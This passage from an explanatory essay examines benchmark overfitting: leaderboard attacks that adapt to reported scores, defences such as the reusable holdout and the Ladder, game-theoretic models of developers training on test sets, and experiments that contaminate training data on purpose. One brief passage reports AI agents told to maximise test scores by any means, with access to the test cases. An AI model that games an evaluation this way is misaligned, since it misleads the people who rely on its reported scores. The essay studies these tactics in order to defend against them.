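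Finally, the attacker answers each question as the majority of the 100 sheets do, and tosses a coin for ties. On any one question, each sheet is right with probability 0.5126, independently of the others, so the expected number of correct votes is 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong only if the count falls below 50, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the expected value. By the normal approximation, the chance of staying above 50 is 60%, so the final sheet scores about 60%. In general the expected score is Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *k* well below *n*, this is close to ½ + √(*k*/*n*)/π.

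The same procedure scores 50% on fresh questions, because coin tosses carry no information about answers that weren't used in the selection. Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, so it keeps about 50 sheets and scores 57%.

Only the last of these 101 submissions depended on earlier scores. For submissions fixed in advance, every score should be within 6.4 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and the best of the 100 random sheets would score about 54%. One step of adaptation produces an error of 10 points. The attack reaches 79% with 1,000 sheets and 96% with 5,000. Rounding the scores does not help much. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, about three points here. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, rounded to five decimal places, which changes scores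 by far less than that.

The attack also shows in what sense a test set is a shared resource. If a developer builds a model without knowing any earlier scores, the model's score is as accurate on a heavily used test set as on a new one. But everyone can see the scores on a public leaderboard. A developer who copies whatever did well for others is also adapting to the test set, even on a first submission, so the relevant *k* can be the number of submissions by the whole field.

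### What noise can buy

When the custodian reports exact scores, the attack's error grows like √(*k*/*n*), so keeping it small requires the number of questions to grow in proportion to the number of submissions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) founded the study of better methods in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, where they proved that a custodian could in principle answer a number of adaptive submissions exponential in *n*. Later results showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can answer many more than *n*² adaptive submissions from a determined adversary.

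A simple method gets close to that limit. The custodian adds a little random noise to every score, enough that swapping any one question for another would barely change the distribution of what developers see. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy, which they first developed to protect people whose records are in a database. It protects a test set because a developer who cannot detect the influence of individual questions cannot tune a model to them. The number of questions then needs to grow only like √*k*. According to *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026), existing efficient methods still have this rate when submissions are fully adaptive.

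### The reusable holdout

A custodian can do even better by revealing a hidden score only when there is something to correct. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this method a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* ("holdout" means a test set that developers do not train on). The method needs a public practice set with the same kind of questions as the hidden test set.

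1. The custodian scores each submitted model on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say four points, the custodian returns the practice score. A little noise in the threshold keeps developers from locating it exactly.
3. If they differ by more, the custodian returns the hidden score with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget of *B* such corrections.
4. When the budget is gone, the custodian stops answering.

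In step 2, the developer learns only one thing about the hidden questions, that the model has not overfitted the practice set by much. If the attacker submitted the 100 random guessers to this custodian, with 1,000 questions in each set, about 93 would get back their practice scores, which the attacker could have computed without the custodian.

In a simulation with 10,000 practice cases and 10,000 hidden ones, Dwork and colleagues gave each case 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst picked the 500 attributes that correlated best with the label in the practice data, kept only those whose correlation also held up in the hidden data, and combined them. Measured on the ordinary hidden test set, the accuracy was over 63%. The reusable holdout gave an accurate estimate. In a second run, 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated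 with the label, and the analyst still found this signal using the reusable holdout.

With this method, a reported score can be wrong by as much as the threshold, so a custodian who uses a threshold of four points cannot rank models that are two points apart. The proven guarantee also requires a very large number of hidden questions. That number grows with ln(*m*)/*τ*², where *m* is the number of submissions and *τ* the permitted error, and with the smaller of *B* and roughly √*B*, where *B* is the budget of corrections. The constant factors are huge. To keep 100 answers within five points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 5.5 million hidden questions even with a budget of one correction, whereas 100 submissions fixed in advance need about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the simulation.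 The method is still a sensible precaution for a benchmark of a few hundred expert questions, but the proven guarantee does not apply at that size.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. In their method, the custodian keeps a record score and a step size. If a new submission beats the record by more than the step size, the custodian publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step size, as the new record. Otherwise the custodian shows the old record, and the developer learns only that the new model was not clearly better.

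This limits what an attacker can learn from the random-guess attack. Among 100 random sheets in random order, the first sets a record, the second does so with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of records is about 5.2, so the attacker learns something useful about five sheets on average instead of 100. In simulations with 4,000 scored questions, scores under the Ladder stayed about as close to the truth as the best random sheet's score would be anyway, while exact scores drifted further and further from it.

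The Ladder's records have an error of at most the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), and no method can do better than the order of (log(*k*)/*n*)^(1/2), even with models fixed in advance. The cube root makes the guaranteed margin wide. For 100 submissions and 95% confidence, it is about 33 points with 1,000 questions and 7 points with 100,000. The Ladder does much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version that sets the step size automatically, the ranking hardly changed. The few swaps among the top ten were between entries too close to separate statistically.

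A custodian can get a tighter guarantee by withholding scores. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents develop models while telling them only whether each attempt beat the previous best. After *T* attempts, there are at most *N* = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1) ways to reach the *j*-th improvement, one for each possible placing of the earlier improvements. The fixed-in-advance bound then applies with *N* in place of *k*. With 5,000 test cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. On all eight datasets tested, agents given only this feedback did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that modify themselves. Its method returns only decisions and divides the permitted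 error among all possible histories of decisions.

The Ladder does not show real gains smaller than its step, which is a problem when leading models are a point apart. If the custodian keeps a separate record for each participant, the method also depends on identifying participants, because extra accounts increase the number of test questions needed. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that this number grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This is a statistical case of Ostrom's boundary principle, since the rule on who may submit determines how long the test set lasts. Blum and Hardt's alternative is to keep one record for each rank on the leaderboard, which works without identifying anyone.

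A more serious weakness appears when a leaderboard ranks models in several ways. Many leaderboards report scores by task and let readers weight the tasks, so a model can set a record under one weighting and not under another. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the number of questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √*k*, which takes only about log *k* criteria. This holds even if the leaderboard announces only the approximate winner under each weighting.

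They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each fake submission was a random rule for deciding which of two real models should answer each question, and a final submission took the majority vote of the rules that had done well. The final submission came first on the reused questions in an average of 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score, and 95.2% when it published task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. It never came first on held-out questions. These attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three, far more than anyone could make by hand, though a program can generate them easily.

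The next table compares how fast the test set has to grow to keep the error at a given level.

| What developers see and do | Questions needed for *k* submissions | Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all models in advance | Order of log *k* | At most about twice as many |
| React to exact scores | At least in proportion to *k* | 100 times as many |
| React to scores with added noise | Order of √*k* | About 10 times as many |
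| React to records on one ranking (the Ladder) | Order of log *k* | At most about twice as many |
| React to records on many rankings | Up to the order of √*k* | Up to about 10 times as many |

### Paying for replacements

All these methods ration a fixed stock of questions. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) adds a way to replenish that stock, which in Ostrom's terms is a provision rule. Developers pay for each submission, and the custodian spends the money on new questions. The scheme uses two prices and is designed to charge developers little if their submissions do no harm.

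The custodian holds two hidden sets of *N* questions each and scores every submission on both. If the scores agree to within half the permitted error *τ*, the custodian returns the first score with a little noise added, and the developer pays the low price. With the cost of one question as the unit, the low price is 96/(*τ*²*i*) for the *i*-th submission ever made, so it keeps falling. If the scores disagree, somebody has almost certainly tuned to the first set. The second set can reveal this because developers never see its scores and learn only that the two agreed. The custodian then closes the round, and the developer whose submission exposed the disagreement pays the high price, which is 6*N* minus the money the custodian already has. This brings the custodian's funds to 6*N*, the exact cost of the two sets of 3*N* questions used in the next round.

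A round can also end when the custodian has answered as many submissions as the two sets can safely support. That limit is proportional to exp(*Nτ*²/8). All the earlier rounds together had at most exp(*Nτ*²/16) submissions, up to the same constant, because their sets were much smaller. The low prices charged over the round add up to at least 96/*τ*² times the logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers. That logarithm is *Nτ*²/16, so the custodian collects at least 6*N*, which is enough to pay for the next round. Whichever way a round ends, the custodian can afford new questions, but somebody else has to fund the initial stock.

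A developer who makes *M* submissions without reacting to any scores pays at most 96(1 + ln *M*)/*τ*² in total, with high probability. A developer who adapts only to its own results pays at most on the order of √*M*, up to logarithmic factors. Both totals are close to the least that any valid scheme could charge. The custodian does not need to know who submitted what or why. Rich developers can afford more adaptive submissions but cannot buy a false score. The used questions become public practice material.

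This pricing scheme comes close to Ostrom's principle that those who take from a resource should contribute in proportion. It differs from her graduated sanctions because a single submission can trigger the entire bill. A developer who has been learning from other people's published scores could be the one who receives it. Woodworth and colleagues also describe a variant that caps the price of each submission but charges more for harmless ones.

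The scheme is far too expensive for present use. With a permitted error of five points, the first submission costs as much as 38,400 new questions, and the 1,000th still costs as much as 38. At 95% confidence, the scheme needs an initial stock of about 73,000 questions, and closing the first round early could cost as much as 219,000. Woodworth and colleagues call their constants pessimistic and expect better analysis to reduce them. A more difficult problem for AI benchmarks is that the scheme assumes a steady supply of new questions of the same kind at a fixed price, whereas benchmark writers have to produce harder questions as models improve.

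Other sciences have a similar problem with shared data. In a 2020 paper on "dataset decay", William Thompson and colleagues pointed out that when many researchers test different hypotheses on one open dataset, false discoveries accumulate even if each researcher follows the usual rules. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten tests and 99.4% after a hundred. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence for each test as the number of tests grows. If the threshold tightens with every new test, each use of the dataset makes it harder for later researchers to discover anything with it.

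Ehud Aharoni and Saharon Rosset's quality-preserving databases address this by charging for access and using the proceeds to add data, so that later researchers have as good a chance of a valid discovery as earlier ones. Woodworth and colleagues (who include Rosset) explain that these schemes assume nobody chooses a test based on earlier results. The high price in the Everlasting Database is meant to deal with people who do.

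### From worst cases to real developers

A worst-case bound has to hold against every possible strategy, including submitting random answers and using the scores to work out the answer key. Real developers usually want a model that works. The attack proves that exact scores can reveal the answers to a test set, but it is not evidence that any developer's scores are inflated. Real competitions have shown little overfitting of this kind.

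Researchers have proposed several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Allouah and Duchi's results weaken that argument for leaderboards with many criteria, but don't establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Bertran and colleagues review other researchers' work showing that overfitting is slower when competing models make similar mistakes, when questions have many possible answers, or when developers' habits limit how they use feedback.

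Bertran and colleagues propose that good methods can be described briefly, and that a short description can hold little information about the quirks of a test set. They had one AI agent improve a model over up to several hundred attempts, compressed its strategy into a 32-token note (a token is a word or part of one), and gave a fresh agent only the note and the training data. The second agent came within 5% of the first one's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. They then gave agents direct access to the test cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on unseen data, and a fresh agent with a 128-token note could not reproduce any of those 38 results. This is good evidence that ordinary tuning need not overfit, but the test sets held at least 5,000 cases. Many language-model benchmarks have a few hundred,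 so chance affects their scores much more.

The mathematics also assumes that information about the test set reaches a model only through scores. A leaked answer key bypasses every mechanism described here, as does practice on exercises that imitate the benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) distinguishes such practice from training on the test data itself. As with Goodhart's law, a score obtained after such practice can be statistically valid and still mislead.

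Outsiders usually don't know *k* for a published test set, because developers can score their models privately as often as they like. Using the test set to choose a model's training settings is common practice, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). Noise, records and prices all require a custodian who controls the scores, and a benchmark whose answers anyone can download has no such custodian.

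## Models of developers competing on a leaderboard

When anyone can download a benchmark's answers, developers decide whether to train on them based only on their own interests. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what happens when developers act on those interests.

Suppose ten developers compete on a public benchmark. A developer that trains on the test gains $3 million from extra customers. It also makes everyone's scores less believable, which does $10 million of damage. The ten developers share the damage equally, so each loses $1 million.

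| Other developers who train on the test | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from training on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

In every row, a developer gets 2 more by training on the test than by holding back, so it doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. All ten train on the test and get −7 each, when each would have had 0 if all had held back.

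As on Hardin's pasture, developers don't restrain themselves because each one's gain exceeds its own share of the damage. With three developers instead of ten, each would bear 3.3 of the damage, more than its gain, and none would train on the test. A market leader that bore 40% of the damage would also avoid training on the test, whatever its smaller rivals did. But if buyers bear 80% of the damage, all ten developers can train on the test and each still have a net gain of 1.

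A fine changes the result if the expected fine is more than 2. If an auditor catches half of all offenders, any fine above 4 is enough. If the auditor catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 40, which is more than 13 times the gain of 3. If the auditor can only strike out the score, an offender who is caught loses that gain but pays no fine, so the auditor has to catch over two thirds of offenders.

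Repeated rounds can deter developers from training on the test even without a fine. If all ten follow a grim trigger strategy, they hold back until they catch someone training on the test, then abandon restraint permanently. The first offender gains 2 once and loses 7 in every later round. Holding back is then the better choice for any developer that values the next round at least 22% as much as the present one, so it requires little patience. However, this threat only works if developers can detect a breach, which is difficult.

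*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, has a similar model in an appendix. Each developer chooses a contamination level between 0 and 1, where 1 means training only on benchmark data. A developer's gain is proportional to how far its level exceeds the average. Contamination also makes its language model somewhat worse at other things and makes detection more likely. Under these assumptions, each developer has a best level that doesn't depend on its rivals' choices.

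Suppose an auditor detects contamination *c* with probability *c*², the penalty if detected is *β*, and each unit of contamination is worth *κ* after its direct costs. The developer maximises *κc* − *βc*² by choosing *c* = *κ*/(2*β*), if that is below 1. Doubling the penalty halves contamination, but no finite penalty eliminates it, because the auditor is very unlikely to detect a small amount.

All developers in this model choose the same level, so none exceeds the average or gains anything. They still lose ability and risk a penalty by choosing it.

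### A contest over rank

If all developers game a test equally, none of them gains an advantage, because a leaderboard ranks models against each other. In Hardin's pasture, by contrast, a herdsman whose neighbours all add a cow still has an extra cow to sell, even if it is a thin one.

Suppose first place is worth 20, ten equally good models compete, and gaming the test costs 1. If no developer games it, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects to earn 2. If only one does, it wins and earns 19. If all ten do, each again has a one-in-ten chance but expects to earn only 1, and a developer that held out would get nothing. Two developers would have the same problem, since each would expect 9 instead of 10 if both gamed the test. The dilemma in the first table, by contrast, disappears when there are few enough developers.

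A serious objection to treating benchmarks as a commons is that if everyone games a test equally, the ranking is still right and the main loss is wasted effort. The objection is only partly convincing, because a leak that reaches every model also narrows the gaps between scores, and developers seldom game a test equally. But it does affect the choice of remedy, since a grazing limit still allows some grazing, while the ideal amount of gaming is none. An organiser might get close to that without asking anyone for restraint, by making a high rank less valuable or harder to reach by gaming.

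Chen and colleagues work out when such a contest has a stable outcome. In their model, developers know how able each model is, but the organiser doesn't. Developers can add training aimed at the benchmark, though each addition costs more and helps less than the last. Their reward depends only on rank. Chen and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, nobody games the benchmark and the models are ranked by ability. A stable outcome exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking would cost the lower-ranked developer at least as much as the higher place is worth.

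Otherwise the contest has no stable outcome. The runner-up trains just enough to pass the leader, and the leader trains enough to retake the lead. If the runner-up then gives up, the leader cuts the training it no longer needs, and the runner-up can again overtake it with little training. Winner-takes-all rewards concentrate this race at the top of the leaderboard. Closely grouped scores also encourage it, so tests are vulnerable both when they are nearly saturated and when every model does badly on them.

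Chen and colleagues propose "tune-before-test", in which the organiser gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before scoring it. Because returns diminish, further practice then improves scores very little. The equivalent on a shared pasture, extra grazing for everyone, would be absurd. They estimated the effect for five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the common training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 common steps, it would take 384,668, though this figure is only a rough guide because it extends a fitted curve far beyond the data.

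The proof assumes that after enough training a model's score depends only on its ability, but a weak model that has memorised the answers can still score 100%. The remedy therefore works against practice on similar tasks but not against leaked answers. The organiser also needs enough computing power to train every model, and the developers' permission to do so. After the extra training, the test also partly measures how well a model learns from it.

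Competition can also stabilise when rewards rise smoothly with effort. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume that developers want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible across skills such as coding and maths. A little more effort then raises the win rate a little, with no sudden jump when one developer overtakes another. They prove that a stable outcome exists if returns to investment diminish fast enough. Investment in their model produces real ability, so competition can be beneficial, unlike overgrazing.

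Developers with similar strengths can end up with similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise. In one example with two equally weighted skills, each developer is four times as productive in one skill as in the other and invests only in its stronger skill.

Raman and colleagues compared this with ratings from Arena, the current name of Chatbot Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers improved most where they lagged, with a 10-point larger gap associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Some still kept distinct strengths. The data cannot show that the leaderboard caused these changes. But if Chen and colleagues are right, narrower gaps make gaming more tempting, because a developer needs less of it to overtake a rival.

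### Rigging a combined score

Many benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, so a developer can choose which tasks to train on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as bribery in an election. The tasks are voters, the models are candidates, and training a model on a task is like paying a voter to rank that candidate first.

On a leaderboard that averages scores over 57 subjects, a model that trails the leader by two points needs 114 more points in total to draw level. If it scores 60% in each of its three weakest subjects, training on those three until it scores 100% adds 120 points and puts it first.

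Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest share of tasks that each model on two real leaderboards would have to train on to come first. The table gives the median across models. "Pairwise majority" requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. "Mean win rate" is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) |
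|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because a large gain on one task counts only for the rivals a model overtakes on that task. The difference also shows near the top of the leaderboard, where rigging matters most. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough for three of the 22 models to rank first under the mean score, but under mean win rate it would be enough only for the model that was already first.

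Finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort under mean win rate is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, since Gordienko and colleagues solved these real cases exactly with standard software. However, they favour the cheat by assuming that training on a task always brings a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere, and that rivals do not respond.

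A developer might also climb a leaderboard by influencing which tasks count. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that divide their effort between real quality and gaming, and can also spend money to shift a benchmark's weights towards their own strengths. In the model, the incentive to shift the weights grows with the rewards for a high score and with how easily outsiders can influence the design. This is a problem for Ostrom's principle that users should help to write the rules, because developers might use their say to make the test favour their own models.

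### Entering the same model many times

Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak. But a developer can enter several copies of one model and hope that one ranks high by chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the lottery-ticket effect. If *n* developers have equally good models, and one enters *k* copies while the others enter one each, that developer's chance of coming first is *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1). With ten developers, entering five copies instead of one raises the chance from 10% to 36%.

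If all ten developers enter five copies, each is back at 10%. This is again a contest over rank, but it also uses up a shared resource, the voters' time. If the number of votes stays the same, each of the 50 entries gets a fifth as many votes as it would with ten entries, and each pair of entries gets about a twenty-seventh as many. Every rating becomes noisier, which makes entering another copy more worthwhile. The pasture model fits this case better than it fits a fixed list of questions.

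Hays and colleagues simulated the effect using Arena's ratings from January 2026. One extra copy moved some models up seven places or more, while the best and worst models gained almost nothing. The gains were largest in categories with fewer than 30 votes per pair, such as coding. Copies of other models can also raise a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that ten copies of whichever model most helped a given target typically raised it by one to seven places, and by 15 at most.

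Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own entries in advance, and that no entry score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer ranks copy A above copy B, and A gets 1,300 points while B gets 1,320 by luck, the leaderboard gives both 1,300. The organiser doesn't have to work out which entries are copies. In the simulations, this removed nearly all the gain from copying and made the rankings more accurate, even when developers made moderate errors in ranking their own models.

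If entries arrive over time, a developer could exploit the rule by adding one copy after another, placing each new one at the top of its list, until one scored well by chance. Developers may also have reason to lie about the order. For example, a company hoping to win among open models might rank its open model above a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model could not lower the open one's standing.

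### When secrecy helps

The models above mostly assume that developers know what the leaderboard rewards. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues collect arguments from economics and computer science for telling developers less. Most of the underlying work concerns employees with bonus schemes or people whom an algorithm accepts or rejects, so it applies to AI developers by analogy.

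Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg showed in 2020 that a test needs some randomness to maximize its efficiency, meaning its accuracy minus the cost of gaming. Suppose passing a test is worth 10 to a developer, the pass mark is 70, and each faked point costs 2. A developer whose model scores 68 will spend 4 to gain 10. If instead each point scored raises the chance of passing by two percentage points, a faked point gains the developer only 0.2 on average and still costs 2, so nobody fakes any. But some good models will fail through bad luck. A hidden test that draws different questions for each run adds this kind of randomness.

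Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) studied incentive schemes that hide how much each task counts. Suppose a developer can divide ten units of effort between coding and safety, and the organiser will weight them either 80/20 or 20/80, with equal chances. Putting all ten units into coding earns 8 or 2 points, while an even split earns 5 either way, so a developer that dislikes risk works on both. Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights can do better than any scheme that discloses them if the developer is risk-averse and knows more than the organiser about its own strengths. A developer that doesn't mind risk may still concentrate on its best skill.

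Keeping the task list secret may even lead developers to improve abilities that the organiser hasn't thought of testing. In the model in *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a developer that sees a published list of tasks prepares only for those. If the organiser draws a task at random from a hidden list, the developer has to prepare for every task it believes might be on the list, which can include tasks that aren't. The benefit depends entirely on the developer's beliefs, so a developer that guesses the list correctly will prepare only for the tasks on it.

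Repeated testing gradually reveals which tasks are on the list. If the organiser reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, the proven limit on the loss from specialisation grows in proportion to *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where *N* is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and eight revealed per round, that fraction reaches one half after 50 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes the scores noisier. New questions of the same kinds don't help, because developers are learning which kinds come up. The organiser has to keep finding and adding neglected kinds of task. In simulations based on models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the loss peaked and then fell with such additions but kept growing without them.

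Openness works better than secrecy when the published tasks cover everything that matters, because preparing for the test is then the same as improving the model, and secrecy would only add noise. Openness can also be better when the organiser doesn't know what developers believe about a hidden test. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues showed in 2021 that hiding a decision rule in such cases can make its decisions less accurate.

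Secrecy can also be unfair, because people who pool their results can work out a hidden rule better than people with less information, as Yahav Bechavod and colleagues found in 2022. On a leaderboard, this would probably favor large developers that submit often over newcomers, who would have to guess. Partly to limit such problems, Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's questions but publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

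## Experiments that train models on test questions

Developers that train on a benchmark expect a higher score. To measure the gain, researchers deliberately add test questions to a model's training data, then compare its score with that of a model trained without them, or with its own score on questions they left out. Because the researchers control which questions leak and how often, they can attribute the difference in scores to the leak. They cannot do this with a commercial model whose training data are secret.

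A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of general text, a stage called pretraining. Most models then go through fine-tuning, a much shorter stage of training on selected questions and good answers. Test questions can leak into the data for either stage.

### Learning a mathematics test by heart

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition math problems. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They trained separate models for each number of copies, from 0 to 3,162, and kept the total amount of text the same. With up to ten copies, the models solved almost no problems, about the same as uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the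 maximum, and the most contaminated models solved nearly every problem.

MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest one's. These models are small, and the same 100 copies would make up only about 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens reportedly used to train Llama 3.

The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems without changing the numbers, and no model solved more than 0.04% of them. When they changed the numbers instead, no model solved any. But the clean models also scored about zero on these versions, so the experiment cannot show how a leak affects a model that can already do some mathematics.

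Reciting a long solution is difficult even for a model that has memorised it. If a model has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, it gets through a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one 2% of the time. The chance of an error depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

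Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, used memorisation to beat a public leaderboard. They fine-tuned old, small models of 23 million to 220 million parameters on the test sets of HELM-lite, a collection of ten benchmarks from Stanford. After about 50 passes through nine of the test sets, a 69-million-parameter model beat the best scores listed in May 2025 on all nine. It scored 88.5% on MMLU and 98.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led both benchmarks, with 80.9% on MMLU and 95.6% on GSM8K.

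The model scored 0% on OpenBookQA, the science test that Hasan and colleagues had left out, while the leader scored 97.2%. Random guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model had probably not even learned to answer in the right format. When they trained the same model on MMLU alone, it scored 89.7% on that test and below 3% on the other nine. A model this small would look suspicious at the top of a leaderboard, but the same training could give a capable model a more believable lead.

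### Answers that nobody could work out

A capable model might solve some leaked questions without having seen them, which makes recall hard to separate from reasoning. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this by testing facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. Each of the 2,048 tasks shows a description of a database query or a short Python program that needs one value. The task also gives four candidate values and an arbitrary code, and a private list matches each code to the correct value. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, and should be right 25% of the time.

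Singh used two much larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, which have about 7 and 31 billion parameters. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour. Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that was not, so differences in task difficulty cancel out. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats.

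| Model and task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming parts of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

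The gains are clearly larger than chance but modest for 64 exposures. A model that recalled every answer would gain 75 points, so these gains correspond to recalling 4% to 14% of the answers and guessing the rest. Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full scale, which partly accounts for the size of the gains. The larger model gained more on database queries but less on Python, so the results show no consistent effect of model size.

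The gains persisted when the tasks were reworded, but every version of a task kept the same code, which the models could still use to look up the answer. The result shows that a leaked fact can be useful outside its original sentence. It is weaker evidence about ordinary questions, which have no such code. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

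### Repetition, size and forgetting

The clearest evidence on how the effect of contamination varies with repetition comes from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They pretrained models of four sizes on web text with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks scattered through it. Some questions appeared 4 times, others up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio popularised by DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

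| Parameters | Not seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

(The paper gives the third dose as 36 copies in some places and 32 in others.)

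Four copies added between 6 and 16 points here, whereas ten copies of MATH had almost no effect on scores. The answer format probably explains most of this difference. To score a multiple-choice question, the software compares how likely the model finds each option, so even slight memorization can change which option ranks highest. On MATH, the model has to write out a whole solution. Schaeffer and colleagues did find signs of memorization with few copies of MATH. According to their fitted trend, a single copy improved the models' predictions of the benchmark's text more than unlimited training on uncontaminated data would, although a trend fitted to such small models may not extend that far.

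Larger models memorise more from the same text. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test questions added 5 points for the model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for the one with 1.6 billion. Training on more text weakens the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points in a run of about 5 billion tokens but made no detectable difference in a run of about 37 billion. Leading commercial models have far more parameters than these models and also train on far more text, so these experiments don't show how large the effect is for them.

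The effect of a leak early in training can also fade. Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked questions into one early stretch of training, then continued with clean text. After about 12 billion more tokens, even the questions with 144 copies gave the 124-million-parameter model no detectable advantage. They saw the same tendency in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Four copies of four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average, but 13% of the remaining training cut that gain to about 2 points.

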